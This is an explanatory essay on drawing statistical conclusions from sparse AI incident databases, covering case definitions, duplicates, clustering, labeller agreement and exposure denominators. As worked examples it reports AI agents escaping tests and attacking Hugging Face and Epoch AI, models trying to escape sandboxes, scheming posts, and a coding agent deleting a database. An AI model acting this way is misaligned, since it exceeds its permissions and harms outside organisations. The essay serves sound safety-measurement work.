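# Drawing statistical conclusions about AI risk from small numbers of incidents

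## AI incident records and the claims made from them

An AI incident is a recorded event in which an AI system, according to at least one source, caused harm or nearly caused it. Examples include a robotaxi driving onto a flooded road and a phone scam that uses a cloned voice. Several organisations collect such events in public databases, and a few governments have begun to require companies to report some of them. Journalists, researchers and legislators use these databases to argue about how dangerous AI is, whether the danger is growing, and which systems deserve the most attention.

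Most claims made from AI incident records rest on small numbers. The databases hold thousands of entries, but questions that inform decisions usually concern a single type of system, harm, company or quarter, for which the count is often three or fewer. Entries also arrive unevenly, because someone has to notice an event, connect it to AI and write about it before a database can include it. Statisticians have good methods for small counts, but applying them sensibly requires knowing how the incidents came to be recorded.

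### Where the records come from

The AI Incident Database has run since 2020, and much other work builds on it. Contributors use a web form to submit events, usually from news stories they have come across. According to Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, an editor files each story as a report, searches for an existing record of the same event, and opens a new incident ID only for a specific event with real harm or a near miss. The event must also pass a but-for test, meaning that the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Editors do not judge whether the allegations are true. They also do not sample events systematically, and most contributors pass on what they happen to read. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, counted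 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from 123 named people.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a larger and more automated collection. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news-tracking service groups more than 150,000 articles a day into events, and language models sort the events that touch on AI into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to harm but has not. The bar for a hazard is low. In September 2026, for example, the live page of the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed a bank chief executive's warning that AI might cost jobs. The software adds articles to an event for four days, and a story that appears later will probably be recorded as a new event.

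Two other collections come up often. The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) takes submissions from the public. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the repository includes events that only might have caused harm. MIT's AI Incident Tracker takes its incidents from the AI Incident Database and uses a language model to label each one by cause, type of risk and severity. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers labelled ten incidents by hand so the team could compare models with people. The experts' agreement on severity was only 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The best model did as well as the experts, but a chart of "severe" incidents still depends on a judgement on which careful readers disagree.

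Some laws require companies to report AI incidents whether or not journalists cover them. Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers "serious incidents" involving high-risk systems: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the provider has 2 days to report an infrastructure disruption, 10 days for a death and 15 days for the rest, and the definition excludes near misses. California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, meaning the largest and most capable ones. Its "critical safety incidents" include death or injury caused by loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The developer has 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if lives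 are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses California's definition.

These laws will add less to public knowledge than one might hope. Mengesha and colleagues note that neither state requires public disclosure, and that no EU body has a mandate to pool and publish the European reports. The reporting thresholds are also high. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in one of the most discussed AI incidents of the year. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but Californian officials judged that the break-in fell below the state's reporting threshold. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, add that the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason not to report, and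 that developers of openly downloadable models cannot see what goes wrong after someone downloads them.

A standing order of the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration requires manufacturers and operators to report crashes that involve automated driving or advanced driver assistance, and the agency publishes the data. Few other kinds of AI harm have comparable records. Mengesha and colleagues put vehicle crash filings in their top tier of evidence, from which an analyst can read the amount of harm directly.

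### Thousands of records, nearly empty cells

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database held 1,200 incidents in October 2025. Mengesha and colleagues found 1,460 in the spring of 2026, and by mid-November the database's front page showed an incident numbered 1828. (Editors retire some numbers when they merge duplicates, so the true total is probably a little lower.) The most quoted yearly figures, from the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, are 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, compared with fewer than 100 a year until 2022. These yearly counts also change, because editors keep adding older events to past years. The OECD's monitor is about ten times the size, with some 17,000 incidents and hazards in September 2026.

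The 362 incidents of 2025 become sparse when divided by subdomain, month and developer. MIT's tracker divides risks into 24 subdomains, which over 12 months gives 288 cells with an average of 1.3 incidents each. Splitting these cells among five developers lowers the average to 0.25. If the incidents fell at random across the resulting 1,440 cells, about 78% of the cells would be empty.

Real incidents cluster in some categories, which leaves even fewer in the others. In an earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, the domain of socioeconomic and environmental harm never had more than 3 incidents in a year. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, sorted the 148 incident IDs that editors added between May and July 2026 into ten groups, ranging from 27 for scams and impersonation to 5 for economic, employment and pricing harms. One of those 5, an allegation about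 fuel-pricing software, has an incident date in June 2022. A sparse cell is a category or combination of categories with very few events, often none. Most cells of practical interest in these databases are sparse.

A high incident count can also mislead. At least 15 of the 148 new incident IDs concern Kosovo. Atherton had seen reports of manipulated videos around an election there, wondered what else the international press had missed, and worked backward through the local coverage. A map of the batch by country would have suggested a crisis in the Balkans, but the cluster results from one editor's search.

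### Six kinds of claim

People use these records to support claims that differ a great deal in what they demand. Roughly from least to most, the claims are:

1. Something can happen. An AI agent can attack the website of an organisation that has no part in its task, for example. One verified case is enough.
2. The recorded cases consist of such and such. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that about half the incidents in the AI Incident Database were intentional, and the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts its entries into 14 themes. The analyst needs the whole record and labels that different readers would agree on. Even then the claim is about the record. Scams may fill it because they are common, or because local newspapers like to write about them.
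3. Something happens this often. The analyst now needs the exposure, which is the amount of opportunity for harm (miles driven, conversations held, agent runs), in order to turn a count into a harm rate, the number of harmful events per unit of exposure. The analyst also needs some idea of the reporting probability, the chance that a harmful event ends up in the record at all.
4. It is becoming more common, or one system does it more than another. Booth (2026), writing in TIME, noted that incident reports had risen 50% a year from 2022 to 2024 and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the 2024 total. The counts did rise, but so did the use of AI and the press's interest in it, and the OECD's monitor page remarks that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. In one respect a comparison is easier than a rate: as Mengesha and colleagues point out, a bias that stays the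 same in both periods cancels out. It does have to stay the same, though, and the analyst has two noisy counts to deal with instead of one.
5. Something causes it. Stanford HAI describes how Grok, the chatbot of the company xAI, produced antisemitic posts in July 2025 shortly after an update that relaxed its safety filters. Engineers with access to the logs might settle what caused that episode. The general claim, that relaxing such filters raises the rate of hateful output, needs the rate with the change and the rate without it, with everything else held equal.
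6. The worst case could be this bad. A database of past events contains only harms that have already happened, and the largest of a few hundred is a poor guide to something that might occur once in a billion agent runs. The analyst has to add a model of how damage spreads, or evidence from near misses and other technologies.

The first claim differs from the others because it is a claim of existence, so one true instance proves it, however that instance came to light. In incident 1828, AI agents run by Trajectory Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety, attempted exploits on the website of the research organisation Epoch AI in late October 2026. Epoch AI published an account of the episode. The incident shows that a safety test can spill over onto an outside organisation, even if a bias towards dramatic stories made it more likely to be included in the collection.

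The case might show that an agent got out of its test, but it can't be used to estimate how often this happens. Nobody outside the testing companies knows how many evaluations ran that month without trouble, or how many others affected websites whose owners never noticed. A single case also can't show how common different kinds of incident are, whether incidents are becoming more frequent, or whether a particular safeguard would have reduced the number of escapes. Nor does it set an upper limit on the harm the next escape might do.

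Verification also matters, because an entry in the AI Incident Database is an allegation that an editor judged relevant, which makes it a lead to follow up rather than proof. In the Epoch case, the target itself described the attack, but Epoch had not independently checked which models took part and so named none. The case therefore establishes what some AI agents can do, but not what any particular developer's model can do. A product can also change while keeping its name, and Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to assume that a system named in 2022 is technically the same as the one with that name in 2026. Nor does the absence of a record prove that a harm has not happened, since a database may hold no case of it in some country simply because no contributor reads that country's newspapers.

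Writers often misuse incident records by moving down the list of claims without noticing. A writer opens with one vivid, well-documented case, which supports the first claim, and two sentences later uses the word "increasingly", making the fourth claim, which the case doesn't support.

### Counts, rates and chance: an invented example

Claims about frequency and comparison rely on a few statistical terms. In an invented example, a company lets an AI agent handle 1,000 office tasks, and in 3 of them the agent deletes files it had no permission to touch. The exposure is 1,000 tasks, the count is 3, and the observed harm rate is 3 per 1,000.

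The count is partly luck. Suppose every task carries the same chance $p$ of a deletion and no task affects another. The number of deletions in $n$ tasks then follows the binomial distribution, in which the probability of exactly $k$ deletions is

$$\binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

If the true chance of the agent deleting files were 1 in 1,000 per task, a trial of 1,000 tasks would produce one deletion on average, but about one trial in sixteen (probability 0.061) would produce exactly three.

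Often there is no definite number of trials. A car does not get a fixed number of chances to crash in each mile. The Poisson model, the standard model for counts of independent rare events, needs only the average number of events $\mu$, and gives the probability of exactly $k$ events as

$$\frac{\mu^k e^{-\mu}}{k!}.$$

With $\mu=1$ and $k=3$ this also comes to 0.061, because the two models give nearly the same probabilities when events are rare. In the Poisson model the variance equals the mean. If incidents average 4 a month, the standard deviation is 2, so monthly counts of 2 or 6 are not unusual.

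Suppose that before the trial began, the vendor had promised a rate of 1 deletion per 1,000 tasks. If that were the true rate, a trial of this size would produce 3 or more deletions about 8% of the time. This 0.08 is the p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the assumption being tested is true. It is not the probability that the vendor is right, which depends on things the trial did not measure, such as how honest vendors usually are.

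A confidence interval gives a range for the true rate rather than testing a single value. For 3 deletions in 1,000 tasks, a standard exact method gives a 95% interval from about 0.6 to 8.7 per 1,000. This means that if the trial were repeated many times, at least 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. The company's interval includes both the promised rate and a rate eight times worse, so three events are too few to distinguish between them.

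Bayesian methods do put probabilities on the rates themselves, at the price of a starting opinion. Say the company considers only two possibilities, a good agent with 1 deletion per 1,000 tasks and a bad one with 5, and gives the bad one a 20% chance before the trial. That 20% is the prior. Three deletions have probability 0.061 if the agent is good and 0.140 if it is bad. Weighting each figure by its prior gives the posterior, the probability after seeing the data:

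$$\frac{0.2\times 0.140}{0.2\times 0.140+0.8\times 0.061}\approx 0.36.$$

A more suspicious company that started at 50% would finish at 70%. With so few events, the result still depends heavily on the starting opinion.

All these figures also depend on the three deletions being separate events. If a single faulty instruction caused all of them, the company has seen one failure, and the interval and the p-value both overstate how much information the trial produced.

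## Deciding what counts as one incident

Before counting, an analyst should decide whether three deletions are three incidents or one, whether failed attempts and laboratory tests count, and which year an event belongs to if it is reported long after the harm. Epidemiologists call the written answers a case definition. The analyst also needs a unit of count and a rule for duplicates. An analyst who makes these decisions after seeing the numbers can unintentionally choose the definition that gives the most striking result.

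A total without a case definition is hard to interpret. Mills (2026) reported in Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which AI models had taken steps that an outside evaluator would consider problematic. The total included both internal tests and real-world use, and both successful and failed attempts to get round safeguards. Most of the incidents had caused no known harm in the real world. Companies run hundreds of thousands of tests, so even a small percentage of bad behaviour produces a total of this size. For example, in an experiment whose tasks could be solved only by escaping the closed test environment, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 model tried to escape in 1.5% of runs. A total that counts both these runs and the breach of an Australian government website depends as much on how much testing companies do as on how often their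 models cause harm.

### Writing the definition

Mengesha and colleagues suggest framing every count as a question with four blanks: among these subjects, with this opportunity for harm, how many of these events happen in this period? Their question about chatbots and self-harm covers conversations between US users and chatbots in which the user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The event is a conversation in which the chatbot encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it, and the period is a calendar year. The unit is therefore a conversation, not a person or a death, so someone who confides in a chatbot for months can contribute dozens. Because the question also specifies the opportunity for harm, exposure is measured in conversations too.

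A definition can be too narrow to use. A search for teenagers who died by suicide with a chatbot's help would find few full matches and many partial ones, such as adults who died and teenagers who survived. Mengesha and colleagues treat finding far more partial matches than full ones as a sign that the question needs revising. Revising it is sensible, as long as the analyst reports both the change and the first result.

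The definition also has to separate harm from the demonstration that harm is possible. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 public records of AI agents failing or being vulnerable to attack, and marks harm as realised only if a real party suffered it. That includes a Replit coding agent's reported deletion of a live database, but not an email that researchers crafted to make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, because nobody documented harm to a customer. Realised harm appears in 184 of the 487 records (38%), but in only 5 of the 285 that came from responsible disclosures and research demonstrations.

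When the definition uses a score, the number of incidents can depend more on the cut-off than on anything else. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched the social network X for screenshots and transcripts of AI systems "scheming", which they define as covertly pursuing misaligned goals. A language model scored each post from 0 to 9, and posts with at least 5 counted as credible evidence of scheming or related behaviour. This produced 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026, of which 516 scored exactly 5. Two human reviewers who scored 52 posts agreed fairly well (0.70, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but raising the cut-off to 6 would have removed about three quarters of the incidents, leaving 182. A cut-off of 7 would have left 30.

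Analysts also need a rule for dating incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared the date when harm began with the date under which a database listed it, for incidents where both were known. The median gap was 117 days, and for a quarter of the incidents it was more than 485 days. A death in early 2024 that reaches a database through a lawsuit in late 2025 counts toward 2024 if analysts use the date of harm, and toward 2025 if they use the listing date. If lawsuits become more common, using the listing date moves old harms into recent years and makes a trend look steeper.

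Tallies by company depend on who counts as responsible. When hackers tricked Meta's AI support assistant into handing over Instagram accounts, the AI Incident Database listed both Meta and the hackers as deployers of the system. Allmendinger and colleagues, who follow the definitions in the EU AI Act, counted only Meta. Of the 3,828 incidents of malicious use in their collection, 1,706 have no named provider or deployer. A chart of incidents by company leaves these out, so deliberate misuse looks rarer than it is in the full record.

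### Chatbots and self-harm: one question, several answers

Mengesha and colleagues put their self-harm question to two databases and got counts that differ enormously depending on the unit.

| What is counted | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI Incident Database, matching entries | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| AI Incident Database, entries about individual cases | 2 | 6 | 3 times |
| AI Incident Database, assessed harm count | 2 | 10,014–110,025 | over 5,000 times |
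| OECD monitor, matching entries | 8 | 77 | about 10 times |
| OECD monitor, individual cases after cleaning | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| OECD monitor, harms in those cases | 1 | 4 | 4 times |

To produce the assessed harm count, a language model read each entry and estimated how many instances of the harm the entry described. Six of the 12 entries for 2025 concern individual people. Three more report safety tests in which testers got chatbots to give bad replies, and a strict reader might exclude these because a tester is not seeking support. The last three are composite entries, which each summarise many cases: a warning from the American Psychological Association about chatbots on Character.AI, a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and an assessment of chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote self-harm and other dangers. OpenAI's statement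 and the assessment of personas account for almost all of the total.

Even with these two entries, the total of 110,025 is probably far too low. From usage figures, Mengesha and colleagues estimate about 2.4 million conversations with a harmful reply in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. But the growth in the assessed harm count is misleading. It rises more than 5,000-fold because two organisations happened to publish something about large numbers of people, whereas the usage-based estimate rises by a factor of 1.7, more slowly than exposure. OpenAI's figure also describes users at risk. Under the question as written, these users add to the exposure when they talk to a chatbot, but add to the harm only if they get a bad reply.

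Most of the OECD monitor's 77 matches were reports of self-harm, coverage of the lawsuits that followed, or general stories about how chatbots respond to people in distress. A death, the family's lawsuit and a later court hearing can each open a new record because of the monitor's four-day limit. After the researchers removed duplicates and composite stories, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

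Composite entries are worth keeping in a separate list, as evidence about the scale of a problem and as leads to better data. They distort the count of events, because one of them can outweigh every other entry. Among the individual cases, chance alone could easily produce a rise from 2 to 6 or from 1 to 3. With similar caution, Mengesha and colleagues' software does not name a trend if either period has fewer than three full matches, and 2024 has only two.

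### Merging duplicates

Duplicates make up a sizeable part of most raw collections. Kumar and colleagues began with 602 candidate records and merged 115 of them into others, leaving 487. Shaffer Shane and colleagues reduced 895 credible posts to 698 incidents. They first grouped posts that described an event in similar words, then merged groups that involved the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days, if the texts were similar enough. Finally, they checked 14 viral incidents by hand, since a famous case that remains as several records can distort a month's count. They acknowledge that the method may have missed some duplicates and merged some distinct events.

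Allmendinger and colleagues had a harder problem because they combined the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD monitor. They counted one harmful event or one continuous episode as one incident, including any later investigation, lawsuit, fine or recall. They counted separate occurrences of the same kind separately, as well as the same harm by different companies. To apply these rules, they joined records that shared an article or a database number, clustered similar records dated within 45 days of each other, and used a language model to divide each cluster into incidents. This produced 9,001 incidents, 6,129 of them from the OECD monitor alone.

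Their rule for doubtful cases is to keep the records separate, because a missed merge only leaves a duplicate, whereas a wrong merge erases an incident. This rule suits a catalogue in which people look up cases, but it is less well suited to estimating a harm rate. Every missed duplicate raises the count and narrows the confidence interval, because the formula counts the copy as new evidence. The duplicates are also concentrated in the categories that journalists like best. A simple precaution is to count twice, once with every doubtful pair merged and once with none merged, and to report both totals.

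Even when reports are merged perfectly, the resulting records differ greatly in size. In the registry of Kumar and colleagues, a campaign counts once, however many malicious files or victims it involves, and one record covers more than 30,000 downloads. The number of incidents is therefore a poor measure of harm, which needs its own column, such as people injured or accounts lost.

### One attack or 700?

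In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability, intending to keep them isolated from one another, and the test led to a break-in at Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of the agents had set up and used a shared message board, and that about 700 went on to join the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) described the scope as much larger than previously believed, since earlier accounts had mentioned one or two agents. A database that counts events would record a single attack under either account.

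The right count depends on the question. This incident counts as one test when estimating how often security tests spill over onto outside companies. Individual agents are the right unit for estimating what share of those on the message board joined the attack, which was about 700 of 1,200, or 58%. But the 700 aren't separate pieces of evidence about how agents behave in general, because they read the same messages and pursued shared projects. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and METR found that 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that traced back to that agent. Without the message board, most of the 700 might not have done anything similar.

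Statisticians measure the loss of information with the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would be as informative as the observations in hand. Suppose $n$ observations fall into clusters of $m$ each, every observation has variance $\sigma^2$, and any two observations in the same cluster have correlation $\rho$. A correlation of 0 means that agents in one cluster are no more alike than agents from different clusters, and a correlation of 1 means that they all do the same thing. The variance of the average is then

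$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr].$$

With independent observations the variance would be $\sigma^2$ divided by their number. Setting the two expressions equal gives the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

The 700 agents form a single cluster, so $n$ and $m$ are both 700. If the correlation is 0.9, the effective sample size is $700/(1+699\times 0.9)=700/630.1$, or about 1.1. The 700 agents are therefore about as useful as one agent for predicting what other groups of agents will do.

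The 0.9 is an assumption, because estimating the correlation requires comparing clusters and there is only one. But the conclusion hardly depends on it. A correlation of 0.5 gives an effective sample size of 2, and 0.1 gives about 10. Adding agents doesn't help much, since the effective size of a single cluster can never exceed $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation.

Weak correlation within clusters also reduces the effective sample size, even when there are many clusters. In a hypothetical example, a company runs 20 evaluations with 50 agents each, and agents in the same evaluation have a correlation of only 0.05. The 1,000 agents provide as much information as $1000/(1+49\times 0.05)$, or about 290, independent agents, and a correct interval is nearly twice as wide as one that ignores the clusters. Clustering also makes monthly incident counts vary more than the Poisson model allows,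 and intervals for counts have to account for this extra variation, called overdispersion.

Kumar and colleagues measured the effect in real incident records. Among 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, 81 (24%) involved realised harm. If the records were independent, the 95% interval would run from 20% to 29%. But many records come from the same website, and a website tends to publish one kind of story. The largest source, a security researcher's site, supplied 75 of the records, none with realised harm. The researchers therefore recomputed the share 10,000 times, each time drawing whole sources at random instead of single records, and the interval widened to between 15% and 38%. Comparing the widths of the two intervals suggests that the 336 records provide about as much information as roughly 50 independent ones. The number may be even lower, because records from different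 sites can describe the same campaign.

### When readers disagree about the label

After fixing the unit and removing duplicates, someone still has to sort the incidents into categories, and careful people sort them differently. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which compares the disagreement between two readers with the disagreement that chance would produce. If $O_{ij}$ is the share of cases that the first reader puts in category $i$ and the second in category $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance, then

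$$\kappa=1-\frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,E_{ij}}.$$

The weight $w_{ij}$ is 0 when the readers agree. In ordinary kappa, it is 1 for every disagreement. In quadratic weighted kappa, which is used for ordered scales such as severity, it is $(i-j)^2$, so confusing a 1 with a 4 counts nine times as much as confusing a 1 with a 2.

Kappa is useful for rare categories because raw agreement can be high even when readers mostly disagree about which incidents belong in the category. Suppose, in another invented example, that two readers go through 100 incidents and each marks 5 as catastrophic, but only 2 of these are the same. Between them they have marked 8 different incidents, yet they agree on 94 of the 100. If each had marked 5 at random, they would disagree on 9.5 on average. They actually disagree on 6, so kappa is $1-6/9.5$, or 0.37.

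In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's pilot of June 2026, two reviewers' severity ratings had a weighted kappa of 0.31. The same reviewers agreed more on the level of legal risk under the EU AI Act, at 0.56. The severity figure uses 100 ratings, one for each of ten types of harm in each of 10 incidents, but ratings of the same incident are clustered, so they provide less information than 100 independent ratings would. The legal figure uses only ten ratings, so changing one incident's label can change the share of exact matches by 0.10.

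The reviewers then agreed on a consensus label for each incident, and the team compared eight language models' ratings with these labels. On legal risk, four of the models did worse than chance. The team had Claude Opus 4.6 read the explanations behind the mistaken ratings and propose five clarifications to the instructions. With all five, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the agreement between the two humans on every classification in the pilot. But the team developed and tested the clarifications on the same 10 incidents, so some improvement was almost guaranteed, even if the new instructions work no better on other incidents. The researchers plan to test the instructions on incidents that played no part in writing them. The sample also contained two incidents from each of the three most common risk domains but only one from each of the other four.

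Agreement between labelers varies a good deal with the question. When Mengesha and colleagues had people judge whether incidents matched a definition about chatbots, the average kappa between pairs of people was 0.87 on whether the harmful event had occurred, but 0.51 on whether the right kind of subject was involved. Allmendinger and colleagues used two language models, whose agreement was 0.88 to 0.90 on the type of risk, but 0.66 to 0.84 on who had deployed the system. Both models come from Anthropic and may make the same mistakes, so the kappa of 0.92 from a separate check against a human reader on 100 incidents is better evidence that the labels are sound.

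Labelling errors do the most harm in small categories, because a large category next door has many more cases to lose. Let $N$ be the total number of incidents and $C$ the number that truly belong to a category. If the labeller recognises a share $s$ of the true members and wrongly adds a share $f$ of all other incidents, the expected count is

$$sC+f(N-C).$$

Suppose a labeller recognises 80% of a category's true members and wrongly adds 2% of other incidents. In 2025, when there were 362 incidents in total, a category with 150 true members would get an expected count of about 124, which is 17% too low. A category with 5 true members would get about 11, more than double the true number, and most of those 11 wouldn't belong there. These errors can also create a false trend. If the small category also had 5 true members in 2024, when the total was 233, its expected count that year would be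 8.6. It would then appear to grow by 30% in 2025, even though its true count stayed at 5.

An analyst who knows how often incidents are wrongly added to a category and how often they are missed can correct the count on average. But when a category has few entries, someone can usually read them all and remove the wrongly added ones. Finding the missed ones also requires searching the neighbouring categories.

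When labels are disputed, an analyst can compute the result under the most and least favourable readings. Kumar and colleagues did this for the 380 records in which they judged that an AI agent had acted, 33% of which involved realised harm. They had marked 113 records in the whole registry as debatable on who or what had acted. Depending on how one classifies the debatable records, the share ranges from 27% to 42%. An ordinary 95% confidence interval for 33% of 380 independent records is narrower, at about 28% to 38%, so disagreement over a definition adds more uncertainty here than the interval captures.

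## Finding a denominator and allowing for unreported harm

A well-defined incident count still combines three quantities: the exposure $E$, the harm rate $h$ and the reporting probability $r$. An exposure of $E$ produces $Eh$ harmful events on average, and a share $r$ of them enters the record, so the expected recorded count $\mu$ is

$$\mu = E \times h \times r.$$

Clustering does not affect the formula, because averages add whether or not events are independent. If some harms are easier to notice than others, $r$ is the average over all harmful events. The formula assumes the record contains no duplicates or false entries.

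For a comparison between two periods, divide one equation by the other:

$$\frac{\mu_2}{\mu_1}=\frac{E_2}{E_1}\times\frac{h_2}{h_1}\times\frac{r_2}{r_1}.$$

The AI Incident Database's yearly count, as Stanford HAI reports it, rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025, a factor of 1.55. If use of AI grew by a factor of 1.5 and reporting became 1.2 times as likely (both figures are invented), then, ignoring chance, the harm rate changed by a factor of $1.55/(1.5\times1.2)=0.86$, a fall of 14%. With the same growth in use, the harm rate would have risen by 4% if reporting had stayed the same, and by 29% if reporting had become a fifth less likely. Even an analyst who knows the exposure exactly can therefore work out only the product of the harm rate $h$ and the reporting probability $r$.

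Editors keep adding older events, so the probability that an incident from a recent year has been reported keeps rising after the year ends. A fair comparison gives each year the same time for late reports to arrive.

### How a harm becomes a record

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and a public database. Take a hiring system that unfairly rejects an applicant:

1. Detection. Someone has to be able to notice the harm, but the applicant sees only a polite rejection.
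2. Attribution. Someone has to realise that an AI system was responsible.
3. Recording. Someone has to write the case down, and the record has to survive.
4. Disclosure and reporting. The record has to reach a person who is willing and free to report it.
5. Capture. The database's contributors or software have to find the report.
6. Scope. The report has to fit the database's definition of an incident.

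The probability that a harm is reported is the product of the shares that pass each filter, with each share measured among the cases that passed the earlier filters. Small changes in the shares therefore compound. For example, if 60% of cases pass each of six filters, 4.7% of harms reach the database. If every share rises to 63%, 6.3% of harms reach it, and the number of recorded incidents grows by a third even though nothing about the AI systems has changed.

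Some harms are much more likely than others to pass all six filters. A fatal collision involving a self-driving car has a good chance, since a regulator investigates and newspapers cover it. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where English isn't the main language. No single victim has the money to sue, and the lender may replace the model before anyone identifies the pattern. Comparing incident counts between these two categories is riskier than comparing counts for one category across two years, because the two categories' reporting probabilities may differ a hundredfold.

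### Choosing what to divide by

Self-driving cars have an obvious denominator in miles driven. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) argues that almost every other use of AI lacks one, and uses healthcare to show that there may be several candidates. An analyst could divide the number of incidents by the number of outputs a model generates, decisions in which a clinician responds to a recommendation, or patient visits during which an AI system is running.

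Suppose a hospital has 20 AI-related injuries in a year, with 10,000 patient visits, 40,000 assisted decisions and a million model outputs (again invented). The harm rate is 2 per 1,000 visits, 0.5 per 1,000 decisions or 0.02 per 1,000 outputs. If the hospital sets its software to recalculate every risk score twice as often the next year, the rate per output halves, but patients are no safer. The best denominator is the number of occasions on which the harm could occur, which here is probably the number of assisted decisions, but Santoro points out that most health records do not mark which decisions AI informed.

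When nobody publishes the right measure of exposure, analysts use proxies. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, looks for an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile. Its incident index averages four series: entries in the AI Incident Database that involve generative or frontier AI, lawsuits, and safety disclosures from OpenAI and from Anthropic. Its usage index combines user numbers, messages, the volume of text models process, and companies' spending on models. From 2023 to 2025 the incident index grew by a factor of 3.8 and the usage index by a factor of 19, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%.

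The size of the fall depends considerably on the proxy for use. Estimated growth in use ranges from 15 to 34 times when one usage series is left out at a time. Dividing public incidents by company spending alone gives a fall of 91% over the two years. The ratio of OpenAI's moderation actions to ChatGPT messages, the only pairing in which both numbers come from one company, fell by just 12.5% between 2024 and 2025, whereas the combined index fell by an average of more than 50% per year. The ratio of public incidents to use measures $h\times r$ rather than the harm rate alone, and Trout and colleagues suspect that under-reporting is growing as AI failures become routine and less newsworthy. The moderation figures include harms that OpenAI prevented, and they rise when it invests in detection.

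### Estimating harmful conversations

Mengesha and colleagues' framework estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods and compares their growth. The analyst looks for evidence in four tiers:

1. Read the number from an authoritative source, such as compulsory crash reports.
2. Combine partial sources into an estimate, using incident databases as a lower bound on harm.
3. Ask experts for a plausible range.
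4. Abstain, if the experts cannot agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

The weaker of the two estimates sets the confidence in the result, which falls into one of four categories:

| | Harm rate falling | Harm rate rising |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rising | Mitigating | Escalating |
| Exposure falling | Receding | Concentrating |

A question is Unclassifiable if either direction is too uncertain, as it was for AI-enabled attacks on large financial companies. Breaches that Verizon attributed to large companies fell from 117 to 50, while breaches across the whole sector, most of them at companies of unknown size, rose from 927 to 1,300. Exposure was even harder to estimate because attackers don't announce their failed attempts. Abstaining is useful here because a regulator can see which data to ask for.

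Mengesha and colleagues worked in the second tier for their question about chatbots and self-harm. They estimated that weekly US chatbot users rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* reports that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied this rate to every chatbot and got about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

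They then multiplied the monthly totals by the share of bad replies in OpenAI's tests of its default models: 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gave totals of 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Harm rose by a factor of 1.7 and exposure by a factor of 3, so the harm rate fell from 0.60 to 0.33 per conversation. They therefore classified the trend as Mitigating.

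Exposure enters both totals, so it almost disappears from the harm rate. If the true share of users in danger were 0.10% and not 0.15%, both totals would shrink by a third and the rate would stay the same. The rate is simply an average of the three test results, weighted by how much people used chatbots in each part of the year. With steady growth through 2025, about 44% of the year's conversations took place by the end of July, 20% in August and September, and 36% after that:

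$$0.44\times0.60+0.20\times0.20+0.36\times0.08=0.33.$$

The fall from 0.60 to 0.33 therefore depends on one company's figures for undesired responses. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* gives good-reply rates of 77% and 91% for suicide-related tests before and after OpenAI's October update, close to the 80% and 92% that Mengesha and colleagues assumed. Using The Decoder's rates instead changes 0.33 only to 0.34.

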